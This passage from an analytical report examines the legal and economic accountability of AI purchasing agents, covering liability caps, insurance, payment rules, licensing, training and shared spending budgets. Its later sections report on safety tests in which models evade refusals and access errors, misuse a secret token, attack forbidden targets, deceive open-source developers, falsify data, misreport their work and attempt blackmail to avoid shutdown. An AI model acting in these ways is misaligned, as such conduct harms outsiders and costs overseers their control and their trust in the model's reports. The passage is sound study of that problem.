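Here p is the probability of a sanction, S is its cost to her, and G is what she would gain. Suppose a dealer offers the office manager $500 to order overpriced chairs. If the firm has a 10 per cent chance of finding out, and she would then lose $20,000 in pay and damages, her expected cost is $2,000 and she should refuse. If the chance is only 2 per cent, her expected cost is $400, which is less than the bribe, so she would refuse only out of conscience.

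For the AI buyer, S is zero, so the product of p and S would stay zero even if the firm raised p to 100 per cent by logging everything the system does. G is often zero too, because an AI buyer that orders $8,000 worth of chairs has usually made a mistake. The sanction therefore has to work through the deployer or the developer, who has a financial reason to pay for a precaution against mistakes when it lowers the expected sanction by more than it costs.

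That may still not make the AI safer. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers can respond to liability by discarding logs or splitting a system across jurisdictions, which lowers p without reducing the harm. A provider may also want to fix a fault but not know how. In one of the paper's examples, LitAI, the imaginary literary agency, has an AI that defames rival authors while pitching a client's manuscript. LitAI fears lawsuits and damage to its reputation, so it pays for monitoring and corrections, but these may fail because much of language models' behaviour is still unexplained. A larger penalty could then do little except lead LitAI to withdraw the AI.

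### A deployer with too little to lose

Even a deployer that knows what to fix may not find the fix worth the money. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed why with a model of accidents in which the person who causes the harm can't pay for all of it.

Suppose a small company deploys an AI delegate that orders materials for building sites. Over a year, there is a 2 per cent chance that a wrong order causes $1 million of harm to other people. A $10,000 precaution would prevent it, and the company has $100,000.

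The precaution is worth 2 per cent of $1 million, or $20,000, to society as a whole. But the company can't lose more than it has, so the precaution saves it only 2 per cent of $100,000, or $2,000. It keeps its $10,000 and takes the risk. In Shavell's terms, an injurer chooses the level of care x that minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, y is the injurer's assets and h is the harm. Here the company would need more than $500,000 before the precaution paid for itself.

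Small assets also distort the decision whether to deploy the AI at all. If the company expects to earn $5,000 from the AI, it will deploy it, because its own expected loss is only $2,000. Society would be better off if it didn't, since even the safe version costs $10,000 to run.

The choice of legal rule helps a little. Suppose the $10,000 precaution cuts the risk from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Under strict liability, which doesn't require fault, taking the precaution saves a company 1.5 per cent of its assets in expected liability, so it needs assets of about $667,000 before the precaution is worth buying. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution isn't liable at all, so it saves the full 2 per cent and needs only $500,000. A company with $100,000 skips the precaution under both rules.

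An A-corp with $6,000 in assets has the same problem. Its AI managers have a reason to avoid only the first $6,000 of damages, unless a court makes the owner pay.

Lawyers and economists have often treated a defendant who can't pay as equivalent to one who can't be found. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* proposes separating the two, which is useful for AI delegates. Registration makes a defendant easier to find but no more able to pay, which is why Rajagopalan's register also requires financial backing.

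### Insurance and bonds

The usual remedy is to require the company to buy insurance. For compulsory cover of $1 million, ignoring the insurer's overheads, a fair premium is $20,000 if the company skips the precaution and almost nothing if it takes it. An insurer that can see whether the company has taken the precaution will charge accordingly, so the company spends $10,000 on the precaution to save almost $20,000 in premiums.

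If the insurer can't see whether a company takes the precaution, it has to charge every such company the same premium. The company then pays $20,000 either way and has nothing further to lose, so it skips the precaution. Insurance can even make the company more careless. If the precaution cost $1,500, an uninsured company would take it to protect its $100,000, but a fully insured company would not. The premium still improves the decision about whether to deploy the AI, because a company that expects to earn $5,000 from it won't pay $20,000 to deploy it. Insurance also ensures that the people the company harms are compensated.

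Much therefore depends on what an insurer can check. Shavell thinks insurers can fairly easily verify that a safety device is installed, but have more trouble verifying behaviour, such as how well a company trains its staff. The precautions for an AI delegate include both kinds. An insurer could confirm that a gateway stands between the model and the company's bank account, and could refuse to pay any claim for which the company has no logs. Judging whether somebody wrote the gateway's rules carefully would be harder, and Muruaga's tests showed how much one missing rule can matter. Insurers may also dislike that a fault in one popular model might produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week.

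A bond can deter harm without anyone monitoring the company. Suppose the company must deposit $600,000 with a third party and will lose it if its AI causes the harm. The expected loss is now $12,000, so the precaution is worth its cost. But the company has only $100,000. If a bonding firm puts up the money for a fee, that firm carries most of the risk and has to monitor the company as an insurer would.

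Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares requiring people to have insurance with requiring them to have a minimum amount of money before they take part in an activity. The best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care people take. If they can't, either may be better, because an asset requirement doesn't weaken the incentive to take care among those who meet it. Both requirements can exclude people whose activity would do more good than harm. For example, a start-up with $15,000 couldn't pay a $20,000 premium even if its AI would earn $50,000, though Shavell notes that this matters less for firms that can borrow against their future earnings.

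Another of Shavell's remedies is to extend liability to a richer party that can control the injurer. For an AI delegate, the obvious candidate is the developer, which can retrain the model and usually has far more than $100,000. This is probably the best argument for suing developers as well as deployers, though it assumes the developer hasn't already limited what it can lose.

### What Air Canada paid

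The defendant in the Air Canada chatbot case could easily afford to pay. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes how Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot said passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied in time, and got no refund.

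The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It held that customers don't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff but never supplied a copy, so the tribunal rejected that defence for lack of proof. The decision therefore leaves open whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline.

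After Moffatt had pursued the refund for fifteen months, Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees. If 100 customers had received the same wrong answer and only one had persisted, the airline would have paid about $812 and kept over $64,000 that it owed the others, so the ruling alone would have given it little reason to test its chatbot. Some evidence suggests that a complaint did more. In February 2023, a year before the ruling, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

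### Who bears the loss when an AI overspends

A customer who disputes an AI's purchase will usually go to her bank or card company before a tribunal. In the United States, three sets of rules apply, depending on how the AI paid.

Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, including debit card payments. Under *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, guidance from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a consumer may give someone her card or login and permission to use it. If that person exceeds the permission, she is fully liable until she tells her bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

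The guidance is written about people, such as a family member or a co-worker. The regulation's text, as Lexaris reproduces it, defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an AI buyer is neither. Its falling outside the definition probably doesn't help the consumer. If the AI is her tool, she made the transfer herself. If the company that runs the AI made the transfer, she gave her login to an organisation, which the definition covers.

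She would be better off if a thief had taken the money, because the CFPB guidance limits her loss from an unauthorised transfer to $50 or $500 if she reports it promptly enough. A transfer also counts as unauthorised if somebody makes it with a card or login obtained from her by fraud. That rule might cover a fake shop whose hidden text leads her AI to reveal her card number, which the shop's owner then uses. It less clearly covers hidden text that leads the AI to send the payment itself, because the thief then never has her card or login.

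Regulation Z caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use at $50. According to the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A cardholder who lends her card to someone who overspends is liable for the overspending until she notifies the card company. These rules protect organisations too, but a card company that issues ten or more cards for a firm's employees can agree different terms with the firm.

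A consumer who paid by credit card can also dispute charges for goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, according to Goodwin's alert on Mondaq. In practice the merchant then bears the loss, and merchants with too many such disputes risk penalties or the loss of their card processing. A consumer who merely dislikes what her AI chose therefore has a reason to claim that the delivery failed. The process also puts pressure on merchants that may have had no part in the AI's mistake.

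Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs bank transfers between businesses. The New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025) sets out a version that lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure, such as a login and a code. If the procedure was commercially reasonable and the bank followed it in good faith, the payment binds the customer "whether or not authorized". The bank can therefore hold the firm to an $8,000 payment made by an AI buyer that has the firm's login and code.

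But the bank must also have followed any recorded instruction from the customer restricting which payment orders it accepts. If the firm had told the bank in good time to refuse orders above $5,000, and no agreement between them ruled this out, the bank couldn't rely on its security procedure to make the firm pay for one. The firm is therefore better protected if it gives its limit to the bank than if it only includes it in the AI's instructions.

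| How the AI paid | If the AI overspends | If a thief steals the card or login |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's bank account | Consumer bears the whole loss until she notifies the bank | $50, $500 or no limit, depending on how soon she reports it |
| Credit card | Cardholder bears it until she notifies the card company, but a consumer may dispute the goods | At most $50 in general |
| Business bank transfer | Firm bears it if the bank followed the security procedure and any recorded limit | The same |

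In all three cases the loss usually starts with the person or firm that deployed the AI, so deployers have a reason to be careful about which AI they trust and how much money it can reach. The developer could correct the fault for every customer but has much less incentive to do so. Card companies can choose to offer more protection, but Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* names American Express as the only credit card provider that protects customers against incorrect AI purchases. It also relays advice to give the AI a separate account with a small balance, which limits the loss without a legal dispute.

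Another article on Mondaq calls the hardest disputes "misauthorized". In these disputes, the AI was genuine, the card was valid and the dealer delivered in good faith, but the customer says she never agreed to the purchase. Each party may hold only part of the record, as with the shirt that an AI bought when its user had only asked it to search, and the loss may fall on whoever can prove the least.

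### Liability that a contract has already removed

A customer who can't recover her money from her bank can seek it from the company that provides the AI, but the payment rules don't settle that dispute. According to Goodwin, a court would look at what the user said, how the AI interpreted it and what records exist. It would also look at the contract, which the provider writes.

Suppose a service charges $20 a month and limits its liability to a year's fees. If its AI wastes $8,000 of a customer's money, the service owes the customer at most $240. In Shavell's formula, such a cap has the same effect as small assets. Apart from the possible loss of future sales, a developer worth billions then has no more financial reason to prevent the loss than a company with only $240 in assets.

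According to *Agents Aren't Agents*, courts generally uphold terms that narrow an agent's duties if the principal consented. They may refuse to enforce terms that remove basic duties of good faith, but that standard is vague, and a customer would have to pay a lawyer to test it. Well-informed customers could protect themselves by paying less for a service that accepts little liability. But few customers know how often an AI buyer overspends, and a stranger injured by a wrong order never chose the service. Because the contract doesn't bind strangers, the threat of lawsuits from them may restrain a developer more than the threat of lawsuits from its customers.

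### Names that cost nothing to replace

Reputation can work where lawsuits are too expensive, but only if a bad reputation is hard to shed. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) presents a mathematical model of what happens when strangers who trade online can start again under a new name whenever they like.

Suppose an AI that sells furniture can gain $500 by taking a payment and shipping nothing, and its operator can give it a new name for free. If buyers trust a new name as readily as an old one, the operator loses nothing by having the AI cheat on every order and changing its name each time.

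Buyers can respond by treating all newcomers badly, for example by refusing to pay until the goods arrive for a seller's first twenty orders. If this costs the seller $30 an order, starting again costs $600, so cheating for $500 no longer pays. Friedman and Resnick call this paying one's dues, and they prove that, in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no other convention sustains much more cooperation. But every honest newcomer pays the $600 too. An entry fee of $600 would let buyers trust newcomers at once, but it would keep out sellers who expected to earn less than that.

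Their other suggestion is a free name that nobody can replace. A trusted intermediary gives each person only one name, using encryption so that it can't tell which name belongs to whom. This is feasible for people, but an operator can create a thousand AI systems in an afternoon, each with an equally good claim to a name. An irreplaceable name therefore has to belong to the person or company behind the AI.

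Some recent schemes for identifying AI agents let operators replace an agent's identity easily. ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain from August 2025, gives an AI agent an entry in a public registry and lets clients post feedback about it. Anybody can create an entry for little more than the network's transaction fee and can transfer it to someone else. An operator could therefore abandon an entry with bad feedback or buy one with good feedback. The public keys in AP2's mandates are also easy to replace. They prove that the same AI buyer signed two documents, which helps in a dispute, but a dealer learns nothing about a buyer from a key with no history.

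Visa's rules of April 2026 require the company that provides the AI to register with the network. A provider that loses its registration can't get it back by renaming its software, so it has a reason to protect that registration. The drawback is that Visa decides which providers can register, and an honest newcomer that can't satisfy Visa is shut out of a large part of the market.

Developers also have names that are expensive to replace. A developer whose model becomes known for overspending will lose customers, and the publicity from *Moffatt* probably cost Air Canada more than the damages did. Customers can in one way know more about a model than about an office manager, because thousands of firms use the model for similar work and can compare results. Reputation is therefore fairly useful for choosing an AI buyer. It is worse at deterring faults that customers don't notice, such as an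 AI buyer steering each order towards a shop that pays the AI's supplier a commission. Customers won't complain about this if the chairs are decent and the price is within the limit.

### What a licence for an AI could do

A licence can cover some of the misconduct that customers don't notice, because it imposes duties that a contract can't remove. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of California's Talent Agencies Act, which requires literary agents to hold a state licence and forbids them to split their fees with the employers they negotiate with. Estate agents, lawyers and financial advisers work under comparable rules. But most of the work AI delegates do now, such as managing email or selling, needs no licence.

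The paper also gives an example of how the threat of losing a licence restrains a person. A homeowner tells his estate agent to describe a cracked house as well maintained, since the buyers won't notice until after the sale. She refuses because she could lose her licence or be sued, and her insurance might not cover fraud. An AI with no safety rules writes the false description. An AI whose developer gave it a rule against fraud refuses because of that rule, so its refusal is only as reliable as the rule. A licensing board could require developers to include such a rule and could test whether it works.

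A written licensing exam works tolerably well for people because someone who has learned the law of agency has usually learned much else along the way. A language model might answer every question correctly and still exceed its authority, for example by ordering $8,000 worth of chairs. It would make more sense to test the AI's conduct, and an examiner could run the same system through far more trial purchases than a human candidate would sit through.

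If an AI buyer makes 1,000 trial purchases without overspending, an examiner can be about 95 per cent confident that its true rate of overspending is below 0.3 per cent. That still allows for up to 300 overspends in 100,000 real purchases. The estimate assumes that real orders resemble the trial ones, that no dealer is trying to trick the AI, and that the developer hasn't changed the model since the test.

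Withdrawing a licence harms different people when the agent is an AI. An estate agent who loses her licence loses her income, and her clients can find another agent. An AI buyer loses nothing. Suppose 5,000 firms use the same AI buyer and it defrauds a dealer on behalf of one of them. If the board suspends only that firm's use of it, the other 4,999 go on using a system with the same fault. If the board suspends the model, it stops every copy at once, whereas no board can immediately stop a bad habit shared by many human agents. But suspending the model also takes a tool away from thousands of firms that did nothing wrong, and a board that expects them to complain may hesitate to act.

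Suspending a model is more like recalling a product than punishing someone. It deters the developer to the extent that it reduces sales, but only if the developer can't make a small change and resubmit the same system under a new name. The board would therefore have to license the company as well as the model.

In trades that already require a licence, a simpler arrangement is that the licensed person or agency can use AI but remains answerable to the licensing board for what it does. A broker who lets an AI describe a cracked house as sound risks her own livelihood, so she has a reason to check the AI's work, at least as long as it doesn't produce more than she can read.

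## Whether training can replace professional socialization

A board can withdraw a licence only for misconduct that somebody has defined. The office manager with the $5,000 limit also avoids misconduct that no rule covers, because years among colleagues have taught her what her employer would object to. An AI buyer has to learn the same things from its training. If it does, a firm can keep its instructions short and needs to approve fewer purchases itself.

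### What a trade teaches

People in most trades can name things that no respectable colleague would do. A lawyer doesn't pay a client's money into her own account, even overnight. A stockbroker holding a client's large order doesn't buy the same shares for himself first. A corporate buyer doesn't tell one supplier what another has bid.

Written rules cover much of professional conduct, but few people learn it mainly by reading them. A trainee buyer sees her manager return a case of wine to a supplier, and is later reprimanded herself for revealing a rival's price on the phone. After a few years of such small cases, she has some idea of what they have in common. When a supplier offers her the use of a holiday flat, which no rule mentions, she recognizes it as the same kind of gift as the wine.

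A new professional's mistakes do little harm while she is learning, and the people who correct her aren't selling anything to her employer. Professional socialization is still far from perfect, since every profession has to expel some of its members.

### How a developer trains a model

The nearest equivalent to professional socialization for an AI starts with a document. OpenAI has its Model Spec, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a constitution. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have. It is 84 pages long and written mainly for Claude to read (Mor, Abend and colleagues, *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). It also gives reasons for its values, which Anthropic thinks make good values more likely to take hold in training,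 though it accepts that Claude's output might not always live up to the document.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the flagship model that the company released in September 2026, gives an outline of the training:

1. The model learns from a very large body of text, whose composition OpenAI adjusts partly to improve later behaviour.
2. It works through many varied examples of how the Model Spec's principles apply to real situations, including what common sense requires of a model that can act.
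3. It attempts tasks, and OpenAI grades the attempts and adjusts the model so that well-graded conduct becomes more likely. Cheating and unauthorised actions lose marks.

When OpenAI deploys the model, it adds a written confirmation policy that lists when the model must get the user's approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain messages. In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, a second model called Auto-review can also block a command as unsafe, and the refusal includes an instruction not to try anything substantially similar. For situations that no rule mentions, OpenAI expects that a well-trained model "should just know that certain actions are inappropriate", which is roughly what a firm expects of its office manager.

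Some evidence suggests that training of this kind changes conduct. Semafor's *Anthropic’s AI ‘constitution’ shows early promise in regulating models’ behavior, researchers say* (2026) reports that researchers divided the constitution into 205 rules and found that newer models, which were trained on it, were much less likely to violate them than older ones. Newer models also differ in other ways, so the constitution may not account for all of the improvement.

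### Whether agents stay within their scope

OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace software for email, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks involved ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions, and files and accounts that were easy to confuse, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without the confirmation policy. GPT-5.6 Sol is an earlier OpenAI model.

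| | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| All misaligned outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Comparing the columns gives a rough measure of socialization. Sol made far fewer unauthorised transactions when it had the rules in front of it, like a new employee who needs the handbook open. Astra did nearly as well without the rules as with them, so its training seems to have supplied most of what the policy would have told it. Even so, 4.3 per cent would be an alarming rate in an office manager. (The tasks were meant to trip the models up, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.)

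Two other tests began just after something had blocked the model's next step. OpenAI built both after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have trained on them. When Auto-review had refused a command, Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5 per cent of runs and Astra in none. When the model had met an access-denied error or a similar warning, Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards that might have stopped the models.

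OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff with each model. A monitoring system flagged serious misconduct, meaning something a reasonable user would strongly object to, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. In one Astra run, a user had asked it to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra took a secret token from a running program's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that program, which nobody had forbidden. OpenAI thinks such behaviour in coding tasks generally comes from eagerness to finish and a habit of treating an action as allowed unless somebody has clearly prohibited it. An office manager with the same habit would consider two orders of $4,000 acceptable because nobody had clearly prohibited them.

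Tests of "dots", OpenAI's name for agents built on Astra that keep working across many tasks, show the same gap between stated and unstated limits. When somebody explicitly changed a dot's permissions partway through a task, it adapted correctly in all 17 cases. In another test, the limits changed from task to task without the user mentioning it, and the dot had to work them out from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. The monitor flagged moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, in 8.6 per cent of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 per cent of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches in either setting. An office manager usually gets better at judging unstated limits the longer she works somewhere, but the dots overstepped more often when there were more tasks in between.

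### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, in October 2026. It cancelled the release on 28 September because, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and at times failed to report accurately what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it had done worse on two safety evaluations, but the original report didn't name them (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), and without numbers outsiders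 can't tell how much worse it did.

The same model had become better at completing tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* relates this to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where a model stops before finishing a task. Jain said it is hard to balance keeping a model within its scope with letting it push through obstacles.

An office manager has to strike the same balance. She should try again if the dealer's website crashes, but stop if a director refuses the order. She can tell the difference because she knows which obstacles are meant to stop her. Training that rewards a model for getting past obstacles in general may weaken its ability to make this distinction, and the case of GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that. OpenAI hasn't established the cause, though it said when it cancelled the release that it would investigate what had made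 the model worse.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company says the model's documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). That doesn't show whether OpenAI has fixed the fault, because a model can follow directions about a spreadsheet very well and still spend money it had no authority to spend.

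### Breaking the law to finish a task

Proposals for law-following AI depend on models that obey the law even when breaking it would complete the task. Breaking into other people's computers is a crime in most countries, so some hacking tests show how reliably models do this.

In one such test, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in nearby infrastructure that wasn't part of the exercise. Attacking that target would give the model the answer. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4 per cent of runs at its highest reasoning setting. Astra never did, and it solved the real exercise in only 1.3 per cent of runs, so it mostly accepted failure. OpenAI says it didn't build any training exercises to match this test, which makes the result fairly good evidence that a general lesson about cheating carried over from training.

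The UK government's AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra sometimes attacked outsiders through open-source software, the freely shared code that other programs depend on. It first made legitimate contributions to a project outside the exercise to win the developers' trust, invented identities to deceive them, and wrote malicious code for the project.

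How often Astra did so depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. It behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A human security tester wouldn't need the extra sentence, because she knows that a client who hires her to test one system hasn't authorised her to deceive strangers. In a subset of runs that were likely to go wrong, Astra considered the question of scope in its written reasoning every time, and often went ahead anyway.

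Astra often asked for permission, as a professional does when she reaches the limits of her instructions. But in 27 per cent of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

The exercise was a simulation, and Astra often mentioned that possibility in its reasoning. If it attacks outsiders only when it has correctly concluded that they aren't real, the result is much less worrying. The Institute is still investigating this. In earlier incidents, however, other developers' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before exceeding their permitted bounds, which leaves some cause for concern. Arbel and colleagues also cite experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down, another crime that no user had asked for.

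### Loyalty and the shadow principal

Scope tests don't detect disloyalty. An AI buyer that steers orders towards a shop that pays the AI's supplier a commission can stay within its limit every time. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the AI pays $450 for an item it had also found for $425. A test for unauthorised transactions would pass the purchase, because the user had allowed anything under $500.

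In the sponsored-product study that Cheong and colleagues cite, models did badly on this kind of loyalty. Most of them put a company's instructions ahead of the user's interests.

Legal scholar Christina Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (2025) that this is a general feature of AI delegates. She calls developers shadow principals because their influence over an AI, though incomplete, is persistent, extensive and hard to see, even while the AI is supposedly acting for its user. She thinks current agency law has no adequate way to deal with them. Stocker and Lehr had already used the term more broadly in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), to include platforms and advertisers.

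The human comparison is a broker who takes money from the other side. Suppose a firm hires her to find it an office, and a landlord secretly pays her $3,000 for every tenant she brings him. Agency law handles this well. The firm can sue her unless it knew about the money and consented, and a court can look at her bank statements.

When a seller pays to influence what an AI buys, the money goes to the company that provides the AI, not to the model, and the model may have no record of a deal to disclose. Its preference for the seller could come from standing instructions the user can't see, or from training, in which case it may not be written down anywhere. A human broker might turn down a bribe because her professional socialization works against it. But when a developer has a commercial interest in what its model buys, the company responsible for training the model also benefits from biasing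 its choices.

A developer's influence can also protect the user, as the confirmation policy protects the firm. Lee wants to keep agency law's tools and adapt them to developers, and the rule on disclosure and consent seems the natural one to start with. It would have to bind the developer, who knows about the deal.

An agent also owes her principal a truthful account of her work, and the newer model, Astra, did much better at this than Sol. OpenAI gave the models tasks that needed a web search when the search tool wasn't working. Sol's final answer omitted this in 77.8 per cent of cases and Astra's in 1.6 per cent. An AI buyer with the same fault might claim to have compared prices when it hadn't.

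Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation, set models a simulated research task on the welfare of AI systems and checked whether they falsified the data. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the prompt included an explanation of the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. This result fits Anthropic's view that reasons help, although here the reasons were in the prompt rather than the training.

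### One training run, every copy

Defenders of training have a strong argument that a norm instilled in a model is present in every copy, whereas a profession has to bring up its members one at a time and fails with some of them. Without the confirmation policy, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 per cent with Sol to 6.8 per cent with Astra. No professional body could improve its whole membership that much with a single change to its teaching. The developer can also test the result before anyone relies on it. OpenAI caught the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before it reached customers, while an employer usually discovers a manager's bad habits only after they have done harm.

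The reply is right about norms that the developer has identified and can grade. But when training loses a norm, that loss spreads just as efficiently. If OpenAI had missed the fault, every customer who switched to GPT-6.1 Astra would have had it on the same day. A bookkeeper who learned her trade elsewhere may query an order that her manager thought was fine, but a second copy of the same model, set to check the first, could easily miss the same problems.

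Copies of a model can behave differently even when they all have the same norm. In the Institute's test with no mention of the internet, one model attacked outsiders in 60 runs and left them alone in 439. Training instils a tendency, not a guarantee, so the number of failures grows with the amount of work. Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks come to 0.06 per cent, which may well be better than many employees manage. If that rate held elsewhere, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

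### What tests can show about unfamiliar cases

Tests are useful for ranking models and finding faults. A model that attempts unauthorised purchases in a simulation has a fault, whatever it does elsewhere. A clean result is harder to interpret, and OpenAI warns that seeing no failures in its tests of restrictions doesn't establish that Astra will respect every restriction in other settings.

Test results are hard to interpret partly because the model may behave differently when it appears to be in a test. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6 per cent of the replayed staff tasks, against 2.8 per cent for Sol. In Apollo's tests it did so in about half of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misconduct there weren't substantial evidence either way. There is still some evidence that the improvement is real. When OpenAI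 counted only the replayed tasks in which neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. But Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning contains, so the absence of such remarks is weaker evidence than before that the model didn't suspect a test.

The larger difficulty is that tests can miss unfamiliar situations, and this would remain even if no model could recognise a test. Suppose an AI buyer places 10,000 orders. Of these, 9,900 are of a familiar kind, and it exceeds its authority in 0.1 per cent of them, or about 10. The other 100 involve something new, such as a dealer who offers a rebate payable to the AI's own account, and it exceeds its authority in 20 per cent of them, or 20. An examiner who tested only familiar orders would predict about 10 failures in the 10,000 orders, but the firm would get about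 30.

More tests of familiar cases would only make the examiner more certain of the wrong number. She needs unfamiliar cases, but she can include only those someone has thought of. Socialized people also meet new cases and sometimes get them wrong, but firms can draw on centuries of experience of how lawyers and buyers go wrong, and only a few years of experience with AI delegates. For example, OpenAI wrote the test with the forbidden target after its agents escaped a hacking exercise and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

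## Whether a spending cap holds when the delegate can be copied

Training can make an AI buyer exceed its authority less often, but as long as some failures remain, the firm will also want to limit how much money they can cost. For employees, firms often set a cap per person. If each of 20 employees may spend $1,000 without approval, the firm could in theory end up with $20,000 of unwanted purchases, but few firms worry about this.

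The cap works because there are few employees, the finance department knows their names, and hiring another takes weeks, though none of this is written into the rule. An employee who wants $8,000 worth of chairs can't easily place eight $1,000 orders herself, because somebody would notice the invoices. She would have to persuade seven colleagues to place an order each, and any of them might refuse or report her.

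A deployer can start 20 copies of an AI buyer in seconds, and no copy risks losing a job by helping another get around a spending cap. The copies may also exceed a $1,000 cap together without meaning to cheat, since each may think the full amount is its own to spend.

Copies are also more likely than employees to fail together. Suppose each of the 20 employees has a 1 per cent chance each month of misreading the rules and wasting the full $1,000. The firm expects to lose $200 a month, and the chance that two or more employees make this mistake in the same month is about 1.7 per cent. Now suppose 20 copies of one model do the work, with a 1 per cent chance each month of meeting a new kind of invoice that they all misread. The expected loss is still $200, but the firm now has a 1 per cent chance of losing $20,000 at once. Real copies probably fall between these cases, because copies of a model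 can behave differently even under identical instructions.

### From separate caps to a shared one

Suppose a director tells an AI buyer to furnish an office for up to $1,000. The system divides the job among 20 instances and copies her instruction to each. Together they can spend $20,000, even though each instance stays within $1,000. The rule that a recipient never gets more authority than the delegator had, called narrowing delegation, doesn't prevent this, because no instance was authorized to spend more than $1,000.

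The obvious fix is an aggregate budget, one limit shared by all the instances that act for the same principal. Whoever manages the budget has to know which instances those are, so the budget depends on what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. In the simplest version, the instances share a record of how much money is left, and each reads it before buying.

A spending cap can still fail when every instance checks a shared record before it buys. Suppose four instances read the record at the same moment. Each sees $1,000 left, places a $400 order and then records the purchase. Together they have spent $1,600. Each check was correct at the time, but placing an order takes a few seconds, and in that time the other three instances acted on the same figure.

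The remedy is to reserve the money before placing the order. The software that keeps the record checks the balance and sets the money aside in one step, and handles no other request in between:

| Event | Free | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| First instance reserves $400 | $600 | $400 | $0 |
| Second instance reserves $400 | $200 | $800 | $0 |
| Third instance asks for $400 and gets a refusal | $200 | $800 | $0 |
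| First instance pays $380 and returns $20 | $220 | $400 | $380 |

The fourth instance is also refused, and the three amounts always add up to $1,000. An instance has to reserve the most its order could cost, including delivery and tax, or the final charge may exceed what it set aside.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for AI agents that pay in cryptocurrency. Its software releases money reserved for a payment only if it never signed that payment. Once a signed payment has left the software, the agent could still send it, so the money stays committed. Wang also points out that a daily budget limits how much an agent spends but not how fast, so a burst of orders can use up the budget within seconds of the day's start.

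In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) tested several ways of sharing a spending cap among three agents running at once. Each agent made one paid call to a language model. A call cost 23 units (thousandths of a cent), but the agents couldn't know this in advance and estimated 31. Khan ran each arrangement 30 times.

| Arrangement | Cap | Agents that got their call | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the balance, record the cost afterwards | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 |
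| Reserve 31 in one step | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 |
| Split the cap equally beforehand, 20 each | 60 | None | 0 |
| Split the cap equally beforehand, 33 each | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 |

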